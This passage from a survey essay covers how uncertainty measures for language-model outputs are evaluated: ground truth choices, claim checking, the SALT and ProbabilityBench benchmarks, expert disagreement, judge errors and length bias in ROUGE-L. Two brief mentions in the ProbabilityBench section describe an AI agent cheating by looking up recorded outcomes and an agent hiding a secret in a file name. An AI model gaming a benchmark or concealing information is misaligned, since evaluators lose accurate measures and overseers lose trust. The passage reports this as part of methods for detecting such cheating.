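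This gave three numbers per prompt, which they plotted as a point in three dimensions. They drew the smallest convex shape around the 500 human points and another around the points for each model and setting. They then scored how closely the corners of the two shapes matched, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The best score was 0.434, for Gemma 2B at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral had the highest average over the five settings, at 0.371.

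By these scores, none of the four models reproduced the human pattern, but the method would miss some failures. The shapes do not show which prompt each point came from, so a model could score well by varying a lot where people vary little, and little where they vary a lot. The score also does not reflect content, since ten stories about dragons could differ from one another as much as ten about divorce. The researchers favoured prompts with stories of very different lengths, so their human writers may have varied more than usual.

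Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used published fiction as the reference. The study covers 28 models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Its texts are *New Yorker* stories from 2010 to 2019 and a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. Sui gave each model a story up to a certain sentence and had it generate the next one. Sui then compared the surprisal of the model's sentence and the human writer's, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. Depending on the model, the human text typically had two to four times the surprisal. The gap was wider for the *New Yorker* stories than for the workshop stories, and wider for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions.

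High surprise does not necessarily mean that people vary more than the model. If people write according to a distribution $q$, their average surprise to a model with distribution $p$ has two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

A model's average surprise at human text, measured as the negative natural log of the probability it assigns, comes partly from human variety and partly from the mismatch between people and the model. When the model scores its own text, there is no mismatch. If everyone ends a sentence with "rain", while the model writes "sun" 90 per cent of the time and "rain" 10 per cent, the human ending has a surprise of 2.30 and the model's own endings average 0.33, even though people do not vary at all.

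Sui recognised that the comparison favours the model's own text. To reduce this effect, Sui also measured how much the preceding story raises the probability of each sentence. The models again followed the context more closely than the authors did, and a check with a separate scoring model supported the main result. The authors therefore probably did make less predictable choices. But each story has only one human continuation, so the data cannot show how much different authors would vary.

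The two studies disagree about instruction tuning. Garces Arias and colleagues found no significant difference in how well base and tuned models matched people, but they tested only two models of each kind. They also measured the variety within ten stories, which need not change when the predictability of single sentences does.

Whether a model should match the variety in human answers depends on the use. If 60 of 100 people say that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 40 say Sydney, a model that matches them is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Such a model would be useful for predicting quiz results, but not for answering the question. A teacher who asks for thirty different story openings may well want the range that thirty people would produce. A company looking for a brand name wants suggestions that few people would think of, so a close match to human answers would be a fault.

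We also have to choose which people the model should imitate. A *New Yorker* author and a Reddit user would probably continue the same story differently, and a request for "a story" doesn't specify whose range of stories the model should match.

### Checking claim by claim

Long factual texts can vary widely, but many of their claims are either true or false. Checking these claims starts with splitting the text into separate statements. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts a model to put one piece of information in each statement and to use names instead of pronouns, so that each statement makes sense on its own. The model must also leave any errors uncorrected.

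The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the number of prizes and their field. The last is false, because one of the prizes was in chemistry. The text is therefore 75 per cent correct if we count claims and 0 per cent correct if we count sentences.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in real responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72 per cent of the claims in its biographies right but only 46 per cent of the sentences. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For ground truth, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim with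 the Wikipedia article on the subject.

Their study compares several ways of scoring confidence in a claim. One of the simplest works as well as almost any other. It samples ten more responses, $y_1$ to $y_{10}$, and averages the probability that each of them entails the claim $s$:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p(y_j \text{ entails } s)$$

Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.79 on the biographies and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the other topics. Farquhar and colleagues' approach, which turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model's answers agree, scored only about 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the lower scores to questions with several right answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to a question like "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Splitting a text into small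 claims was supposed to avoid the problem of multiple right answers, but turning those claims into questions can bring it back.

Confidence scores for claims also make it possible to edit a response. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72 to about 90 per cent. Out of every 100 claims, the cut removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving about 45 true and 5 false. A journalist who will print every sentence might accept losing that many true claims, but someone looking for leads to investigate might not.

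Long responses, like short ones, can agree with each other and still be wrong. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a person's profession wrong and then generated a life story to fit. Its sampled biographies were similar and all false. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers. The details of a biography depend on one another, so ten agreeing biographies may repeat a single wrong guess. Checking the claims against an outside source avoids this problem if the source covers them.

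Checking claims against an outside source still has limits. Bouchard and colleagues left subjective claims out of their claim-level tests because nobody can verify them definitively. An article may also omit a true detail, and checking claims one at a time misses what their order implies. Suppose a patient developed a rash and then took penicillin for an unrelated infection. A summary that says "The patient took penicillin. The patient developed a rash" contains two true claims, but a doctor who reads it may record an allergy the patient doesn't have.

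*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test set for errors of this kind. Its texts are summaries of books and television episodes that GPT-4o mini was prompted to rewrite so that each claim is correct but the overall story is wrong. A checker that verifies each claim separately cannot detect these errors.

### Long tasks with one exact answer

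Claim checking depends on a model to split the text and another to mark the pieces, and either can make mistakes. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided both steps by inventing tasks that have one long correct answer. Their benchmark, SALT, consists mainly of these six:

| Task | What the model must write |
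|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | every entry of the product of two matrices |
| Kronecker product | each entry of one matrix times each entry of another |
| Code | the output of a Python function for a given input |
| First-order logic | all variables whose truth value follows from given formulas |
| DNA translation | the complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G |
| Word collection | all words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order |

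A program generates each task and its answer, so it can produce unlimited new examples that no model can have memorised. Another program compares each unit of the response, such as a matrix entry or a DNA letter, with the unit at the same position in the correct answer. The evaluation covered more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

This marking involves no judgement, but it is strict. The complement of ATCGGA is TAGCCT. If a model leaves out the A and writes TGCCT, only two of its five letters are in the right place. On average, 37.8 per cent of the letters in the DNA task were correct, about the same as for the logic task, even though the DNA rule is trivial. Some of these errors may be correct letters in shifted positions. Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving alignment, which changed the results on certain tasks, but they consider the strict version more realistic.

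Their main finding about uncertainty was that confidence scores could not reliably locate errors within a response. For many models, the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect units in the same response was between 0.45 and 0.7. Confidence was more informative about whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. They used scores based on token probabilities and on stated confidence, so we can't infer from these results how well semantic entropy would have done.

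They also compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions of the same size trained to reason before answering. Reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78 per cent relative to the ordinary version, but lowered AUROC by 23 per cent, meaning that the models' confidence was a poorer guide to which units were wrong.

Early mistakes made later ones more likely. When 15 per cent of the preceding units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. A skipped DNA letter could produce this pattern by itself, because it shifts everything after it. To test whether earlier mistakes themselves affected later accuracy, Amit and colleagues changed earlier letters in the DNA task and had the model write a later one again. Accuracy fell, which fits the invented biographies that Fan and colleagues describe.

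Some of SALT's results hold on other tests. Amit and colleagues ranked their confidence scores by AUROC on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, and for whole lines the two rankings had a correlation of 0.68. The SALT ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Neither AIME nor MMLU-Pro tests open-ended writing, and SALT is precise because it excludes paraphrases and alternative answers. Noisy labels cannot explain a measure's failure on SALT, but success there would not show that the measure can find errors in an essay.

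### Exact probabilities

A single outcome can show whether a prediction came true, but not whether its probability was right. If a model gives a company a 12 per cent chance of default and the company survives, that outcome is also consistent with a chance of 1 or 30 per cent. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes this doubt by simulating three small worlds in which every probability can be calculated. Models predict whether a conference will accept a paper, whether an AI agent has hidden a secret in a file name, and whether a company will default on its debts.

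In each world, a set of hidden facts $z$ determines the outcome through a fixed rule, $g(z)$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model reads a short memo $x$ that reveals only some of these facts. The exact probability of a yes is the share of the hidden states compatible with the memo that lead to a yes, weighted by how probable each state is:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{z \text{ fits } x} P(z)\,g(z)}{\sum_{z \text{ fits } x} P(z)}$$

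If three states fit a memo, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and only the first leads to default, the exact probability of default is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. The models don't have access to the rules of the world, so Dai and colleagues also gave them 25 example memos with their outcomes.

They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reported and exact probabilities, which reveals errors that calibration alone would miss. Suppose half of the memos have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all outcomes are yes, but its average divergence is 0.37. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for conference papers, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for the other two worlds.

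Scoring against exact probabilities can also reveal cheating. An agent that looks up the recorded outcomes can reach 100 per cent accuracy on the test. When Dai and colleagues scored such predictions against the exact probabilities instead, the predictions' average accuracy fell below what an honest forecaster could achieve from the memos.

ProbabilityBench removes more guesswork than any other approach here, but it only covers yes-or-no questions. Its designers can calculate the chance that a company defaults because the benchmark's world contains facts that determine whether it does. They couldn't calculate a probability for how a story should continue, because no hidden fact determines that.

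### Pairs of prompts in a known order

Nobody can count the acceptable responses to "Write an email", but there must be more of them than for "Write an email to Dan", since every email to Dan is also an email. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) built GSSBench, a benchmark of 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one allows more answers than the other. They made the pairs by adding requirements to a prompt, joining alternatives with "or", lengthening a list of options, or asking for anything except a certain kind of text. Some pairs are factual, such as "What is the fastest land animal?" and "Name a land animal." For each pair, a measure gets a point if it gives a higher score to the prompt that allows more answers.

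The team sampled ten responses per prompt from Llama 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Semantic entropy ordered between 48 and 58 per cent of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50. One likely reason for the low accuracy is the small sample. Ten emails will probably fall into ten meaning classes whether or not they are addressed to Dan, so the entropy would hardly differ.

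Two versions of EigenScore did better, with 59 to 75 per cent. EigenScore turns the responses into vectors and measures how widely they spread, so it can still distinguish ten similar emails from ten very different ones. The smallest Qwen3 model had better results than the largest on seven of the eight measures.

A measure can score low because of its own flaws or because of the model's. One pair of prompts asks for a choice between cyan and pink, and then for a choice among six colours that include both. If a model always picks cyan, an accurate measure of its variety gives both prompts the same value and so loses the point for that pair. Yu and colleagues assume that models come close enough to the right amount of variety for the comparison to be informative. That assumption is doubtful for the instruction-tuned models that Tomov and colleagues studied, which usually gave one answer where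 several were correct.

The pairs also specify only how many answers a prompt allows, not how many different answers a model should give. GSSBench is therefore most relevant when variety is part of the purpose, as in brainstorming. It does not test whether any single response is good.

### When experts disagree

In medicine and other specialised fields, evaluators often ask several experts and take the majority view as ground truth. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026, first posted as *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs*) that this can make a weak model look like an expert.

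An expert's answer can be modelled as the toss of a biased coin. If three out of five radiologists see a sign of disease in an X-ray, the model gives another radiologist a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority. Over many cases like this, an expert's expected accuracy is 60 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On 100 cases, the expert's chance of getting at least 80 right is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten experts agree on each case, that chance rises to 99 per cent.

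To test this model, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine conditions. They compared three other radiologists with GPT-5.1 and several versions of Gemini. The table shows the accuracy for one of the nine labels, which records whether the image contains a support device such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Size of the majority | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
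|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The models were 5 to 7 percentage points behind the radiologists on the contested X-rays and 26 points behind on those where the five had agreed. Someone who tested the models mainly on contested cases could conclude that they were nearly as good as doctors. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

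The coin model gives the accuracy of an expert who votes like the group, but a model that had learned to predict the majority could score higher. The majority varies from panel to panel, however. If 60 per cent of all radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five will vote against it about 32 per cent of the time, so even a model that always picked the profession's majority view would match the panel on only about 68 per cent of such cases.

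Some researchers would rather keep the disagreement than settle it by a vote. *Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, a talk abstract from Warwick Business School, proposes inferring the probability of each possible medical condition from experts' answers. The speaker argues that ignoring this uncertainty makes models look better than they are. However, the share of experts who name a condition is not the probability that the patient has it. Five radiologists can all miss a fracture that a later scan or operation reveals.

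Experts may also disagree because they have different purposes. Two radiologists can see the same faint shadow and agree that it has a 10 per cent chance of being a tumour. One reports it because missing a tumour would be dangerous, while the other leaves it out because the patient is too frail for surgery. A vote would mark one as wrong, although they agree about the X-ray and differ only about what the report is for.

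## How far can tests of uncertainty measures be trusted?

Once researchers have chosen a ground truth, a person or a program has to compare every response with it. Mistakes in that comparison can make an uncertainty measure look better or worse than it is.

Researchers usually compute AUROC from each response's confidence and a judge's verdict on whether the response is correct. The table shows six invented responses to six questions. The judge makes two mistakes. It rejects B, which is long but correct, and accepts E, which is short but wrong.

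| Response | Words | Confidence | Correct? | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.95 | yes | correct |
| B | 14 | 0.85 | yes | incorrect |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | yes | correct |
| D | 9 | 0.50 | no | incorrect |
| E | 2 | 0.35 | no | correct |
| F | 11 | 0.20 | no | incorrect |

All three correct responses have higher confidence than all three incorrect ones, so the true AUROC is 1. But the judge labels A, C and E as correct. A has higher confidence than B, D and F, while C has higher confidence than only two of them and E than only one. Under the judge's labels, the correct response therefore has the higher confidence in six of nine pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

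Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and the judge gets each mark wrong with probability $p$, whatever the measure's confidence. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derived the result:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

If the judge makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better measure still scores higher.

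The order of the measures can change when the judge's mistakes are related to a measure's scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that a measure looks better than it is if the judge tends to wrongly accept the responses that the measure scores as confident. The measure looks worse than it is if the judge tends to wrongly reject those responses.

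### How often do researchers check the judge?

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive for computational linguistics. Of these, 61 (91 per cent) used an automated judge to mark responses. The most common judge was a language model, used in 26 papers. Nineteen papers used the number of words a response shares with the reference answer, 14 used exact or near-exact matches, and 11 used similarity in meaning. Some papers used several judges, and Ilia and Aziz could not identify the judge in seven. Only 14 of the 61 papers (23 per cent) compared the judge's marks with those given by people.

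To find out how much this matters, Ilia and Aziz took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. Four small models answered them: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. One researcher marked every response, and the other marked two of the twelve sets of responses again. Their agreement on those two sets was 0.88 and 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

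They ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC using the human marks, then repeated the ranking with automated judges that ranged from exact matching to GPT-5.4 mini. They graded each judge by its F1 score, which is high only if the judge accepts most of the correct responses and few incorrect ones. With good judges (F1 above 0.7), the measure that ranked best using the human marks had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3. With poor judges (F1 below 0.3), its average rank fell to between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

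The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions. The table shows the AUROC of three measures, averaged over the judges in each group.

| Measure | Human marks | Good judges | Medium judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict on its answer (truly best) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy (truly fourth) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Entropy over strings (truly last) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

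Poor judges make the best measure appear worse than guessing, and make a measure barely better than guessing appear useful. Some of these judges are in common use. For example, exact matching was a poor judge of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on TriviaQA.

In each of the other three combinations, the best measure was based on the probability of the response, and it still ranked near the top when the judges were poor.

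Each set had only 100 responses, so chance can easily shift an AUROC by 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B on ambiguous questions, the best and fourth-best measures differed by 0.03 with human marks, so their order may be due to chance. A fall from 0.79 to 0.42 is far too large for chance to explain.

A high F1 score did not guarantee a reliable test. Among judges with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of measures much better than others, because the ranking depends on which responses a judge gets wrong. For example, a judge that makes its mistakes on responses with high stated confidence will distort the result for stated confidence more than a judge that makes equally many mistakes elsewhere. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking both whether a judge's marks are accurate and whether they produce the same ranking of measures as human marks. They found that a fairly small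 number of human marks was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

### When the judge and the measure both respond to length

ROUGE-L, a metric that Kuhn and colleagues used in the first tests of semantic entropy, compares a response with a reference answer by their shared words. If $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order (other words may come in between), and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual version of the score is:

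$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the reference answer is "Charles Darwin".

| Response | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Charles Darwin" | yes | 1.00 |
| "Charles Dickens" | no | 0.50 |
| "The author of The Origin of Species was the English naturalist Charles Darwin" | yes | 0.27 |

The full sentence scores lower than the wrong name because its extra words increase $m$. The probability of a response also falls with its length. If we use this probability as confidence and ROUGE-L to measure correctness, short responses will score higher on both. The two scores can then agree even when neither is closely related to correctness.

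On the six responses at the start of this section, a measure that gives shorter responses higher confidence has a true AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUROC is 1 when computed with the judge's marks, because the judge accepted the three shortest responses.

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in responses from Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B to questions from four datasets. They also had four people mark each of 450 responses by Qwen2.5 7B. The first two columns of figures below give rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and each of the four people.

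| Judge | Correlation with response length | Correlation with response probability | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Share of the reference found in the response, cut-off 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare facts | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B with a prompt | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.80–0.85 |

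The probability of a response had a correlation of −0.9 with its length, so it agreed well with ROUGE-L but hardly at all with the judges that people agreed with most. Response length, when used as an uncertainty measure, was competitive with the real measures under ROUGE-L and similar metrics but came last with AlignScore or Qwen2.5 72B as the judge.

The bias can also affect measures trained on a judge's labels. Santilli and colleagues trained a classifier to predict errors from a model's internal states. Its scores had a correlation of −0.7 with length when the training labels came from ROUGE-L, and zero when they came from a language model.

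The people in this study agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the two best automated judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. Santilli and colleagues recommend language models as judges for this reason. But they warn that if the same model acts as the judge and supplies the uncertainty score, the two may share biases that are harder to detect than length bias.

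### Where to draw the line for "correct"

ROUGE-L gives a graded score, but AUROC needs each response labelled correct or incorrect, so researchers choose a cut-off. In the Darwin example, a cut-off of 0.3 accepts Dickens and rejects the full sentence. A cut-off of 0.1 accepts all three responses.

No single ROUGE-L cut-off works well on every dataset. On TriviaQA, Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's agreement with people was 0.41 to 0.47 with a cut-off of 0.1, but below 0.1 with a cut-off of 0.3. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 with a cut-off of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, agreement over all 450 responses was no better than chance.

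Even with perfect marking, the cut-off can decide which measure wins. Suppose we know exactly what share of the claims in four biographies is right, and two measures give these confidences:

| Biography | Claims that are right | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Q | 80% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| R | 60% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| S | 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If a biography needs at least 90 per cent of its claims right to count as correct, only P qualifies. Measure X then has an AUROC of 1 and measure Y has 0.33. If 50 per cent is enough, only S fails, and the two AUROCs swap. X therefore better suits a publisher who will print a biography unchanged, while Y better suits an editor who will check every claim anyway and only wants to avoid hopeless drafts.

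Researchers can avoid the cut-off by correlating confidence with the share of correct claims. The rank correlation is 0.2 for X and 0.4 for Y. By this test Y is the better measure for every user, but X is actually better for the publisher.

### Averaging over judges and ranking by Elo

If the result depends on the judge, researchers can make a measure look good by choosing a judge that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could improve a measure's ranking, comparing 14 measures on question-answering datasets. When a range of language models marked the answers, the probability of the least likely token ranked among the top three measures in 12.5 per cent of tests. When the researchers chose the judge and its settings to favour this measure, the figure rose to 50 per cent. For the probability of the whole response, it rose from 37.5 to about 69 per cent.

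Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges and average the results. The judges were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3, with two prompts and two temperatures. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, so a result could be off by 0.08 in either direction. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

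By this standard, many published differences are small. In the first tests of semantic entropy, for example, its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than that of entropy over strings. A strict or lenient judge may shift both AUROCs in the same direction, so the difference between them can be steadier than the AUROCs themselves. But a difference that small still needs to be checked with more than one judge.

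The standard deviation measures how much the judges differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If every judge wrongly rejects the same unusual but correct answer, averaging their judgments does not correct the error.

The averaged marks also complicate the findings about length. Answer length was among the top three measures in 31 per cent of the tests, even though language models did the marking. Models may ramble when they do not know an answer, which would make length a real sign of error. Santilli and colleagues had asked their models for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for rambling. A measure that responds to length is therefore not necessarily flawed, but we cannot tell whether it is by using a judge that also responds to length.

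Ielanskyi and colleagues also wanted a summary of many tests in one number, so they borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two measures, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. All measures start at 1,000 points. If measures A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the rating system expects A to win with probability:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

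After the game, A's rating changes by $2(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A measure with 1,100 points should beat one with 1,000 about 64 per cent of the time. It gains 0.72 points if it does and loses 1.28 if it doesn't. The team repeated this 100,000 times with randomly chosen games.

The games covered question answering, code and texts that had to meet set constraints. They also tested whether uncertainty rises for unanswerable questions or passages with shuffled words. Programs could check the code and constrained texts exactly, without a judge. The models included Llama 3 8B and 70B, Phi 3.5, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and Falcon Mamba 7B.

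No measure was best on every task. Simple measures were often competitive, especially outside question answering, and the probability of the response did well on code. Asking a model whether its own answer was true did not stand out on any task. Ielanskyi and colleagues also concluded that length normalisation was harmful almost everywhere except on shuffled passages. But in their question-answering tests, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three 56 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for ordinary semantic entropy.

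An Elo rating doesn't reflect the size of each win, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.2. It also depends on the mix of tasks, so a measure could get a high overall rating by doing well on trivia questions. A developer who only needs to check code should look at the rating for code.

### What a score can be tested against

The tests with unanswerable questions and shuffled passages do not measure whether a response is correct. In their survey of 159 papers, Liang and colleagues distinguish four things that an uncertainty score may be meant to predict, and some of the papers cover more than one.

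| Target | What the score should reveal | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | whether the response is right | 146 |
| Grounding | whether a supplied source supports the response, or whether the model used that source | 11 |
| Underspecification | whether the prompt has no valid answer, has several readings or is unlike the training data | 3 |
| Faithfulness | whether the response reflects the model's own knowledge or reasoning | 6 |

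Suppose a visitor gives a model a museum's leaflet and asks when the museum opens. The leaflet lists ten, but the museum now opens at nine. The response "ten" is grounded in the leaflet but incorrect. The response "nine" is correct but not grounded, because the leaflet doesn't support it. If the museum opens later on Sundays, the question is also underspecified, because the visitor has not named a day. If the model expresses certainty about "nine" but answers "ten" in half of its samples, its stated confidence is not faithful.

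One score cannot serve all four targets equally well. A warning about the response "ten" would help the visitor, but it would be a false alarm for an editor who is only checking whether a summary matches the leaflet. We would need a score that responds to missing information to decide whether the model should ask which day the visitor means. Agreement between samples may not respond to it, since the models tested in *Why Don't You Know?* usually filled such gaps the same way every time.

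Faithfulness is the only one of the four that can be tested without ground truth, because researchers can compare two signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and the agreement among its samples. A model can therefore pass this test by stating high confidence in a false answer, as long as its samples consistently give that answer.

The field focuses heavily on correctness, so we know much less about the other three targets. Of the 146 papers on correctness, 81 report only how well the scores rank responses, not whether the scores are calibrated. Liang and colleagues add that papers often don't state their standard of correctness, even though readers compare their results.

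### Would a better judge be enough?

A better judge would make fewer mistakes in applying its instructions, but somebody still has to write them. Suppose the reference answer to the question about the Berlin Wall is "9 November 1989", and a measure gives these confidences to five responses:

| Response | Confidence | Less specific answers allowed | Exact date required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1989" | 0.9 | correct | incorrect |
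| "November 1989" | 0.8 | correct | incorrect |
| "9 November 1989" | 0.6 | correct | correct |
| "10 November 1989" | 0.4 | incorrect | incorrect |
| "1990" | 0.3 | incorrect | incorrect |

The AUROC is 1 under the first instruction and 0.5 under the second, although the judge makes no mistakes under either. The first instruction is common and suits the student with the timeline. An archivist who relied on the AUROC of 1 would trust a measure that assigns its highest confidence to the two answers they cannot use.

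Human marks depend on instructions too. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to decide whether a response meant the same as the reference answer, without using their own knowledge. The high agreement between annotators shows that they understood the task in the same way, but not that the reference answers were true. Ilia and Aziz required a correct response to contain at least one of the reference answers, so annotators had to mark a valid answer wrong if it was not on the list. Refusals also counted as wrong, and annotators did not have to check extra claims unless these were nonsensical. Those rules are reasonable for a quiz, but in medical advice a refusal may be better than a guess, and a false extra claim may be dangerous.

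The wording of a judge's prompt matters most when good responses can differ in content. Ielanskyi and colleagues used one prompt that asked whether a response meant the same as the reference answer, and another that presented the reference as an example and asked whether the response was correct. When the task was to write a text that met set constraints, a valid response could mean something completely different from the reference. Only the largest judges, given the second prompt, produced a ranking of the uncertainty measures at all similar to the one from exact checks.

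This also limits what averaging over judges can achieve. The average is more reliable than any one judge if the judges apply the same standard and make different mistakes, but if their prompts set different standards, it mixes answers to different questions. In the Berlin Wall example, the average would be 0.75, which is wrong for both the student and the archivist.

A developer who knows what the responses are for can state that purpose in the judge's instructions, have people mark a sample using the same instructions, and check that the uncertainty measures rank similarly under both sets of marks. This takes little work or money for short factual answers. Ilia and Aziz marked only 100 responses per set, and Ielanskyi and colleagues spent about 40 dollars on all their automated judging. Longer responses are harder to mark because people may disagree about which omissions and errors matter.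 Neither Ilia and Aziz nor Santilli and colleagues tested their judges on long responses, so their evidence for good judges does not extend to essays or treatment plans.

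## Can uncertainty be defined as expected loss for a given task?

A judge's instructions can reflect what a response is for, but most uncertainty scores ignore this purpose. Wang and Holmes account for it by first defining a loss for the task, which measures how bad it would be to give one response when another is the true one. They then define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any response could achieve, assuming that the model's predictive distribution is right.

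### The best response and its risk

Write $r(y', y)$ for the loss from giving response $y'$ when the true response is $y$. (Utility is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a small loss means a high utility.) For a prompt $x$, the best response $\hat{y}$ and the Bayes risk $R$ are:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[r(y', y)\big], \qquad R(x) = \min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[r(y', y)\big]$$

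Both formulas treat every response the model might give as a possible truth, and the probability of that response as the chance that it is true. The response $\hat{y}$ is the candidate with the smallest average loss, and $R$ is that loss.

The simplest choice is 0–1 loss, which is 0 if two responses are the same for the purpose and 1 otherwise. For the ten answers about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Bayes risk is 0.6 for the archivist, because the most common exact date appears in only four of them. It is 0.1 for the student who needs the year, and 0 for the person who only wants to know whether the Wall fell before the Soviet Union dissolved. Entropy put the three in the same order, but the risk is easier to interpret because, if the model's distribution is right, it is the chance that the best available answer will be no use.

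A loss can also describe purposes that do not sort answers into classes. Suppose someone asks for a year and accepts errors of up to one year, so the loss is 0 for those errors and 1 for larger ones. If a model answers "1988" three times, "1989" four times and "1990" three times, the answer "1989" has a risk of 0, although the entropy over years is 1.57 bits.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula for the best response to 2002 work on machine translation. Searching all possible texts is impossible, so the usual method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples a set of responses and treats them both as candidates and as possible truths. It compares each candidate with the whole sample and returns the one with the highest average utility. This takes 400 comparisons for 20 samples. Wang and Holmes use the winning response's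 average utility as a measure of uncertainty.

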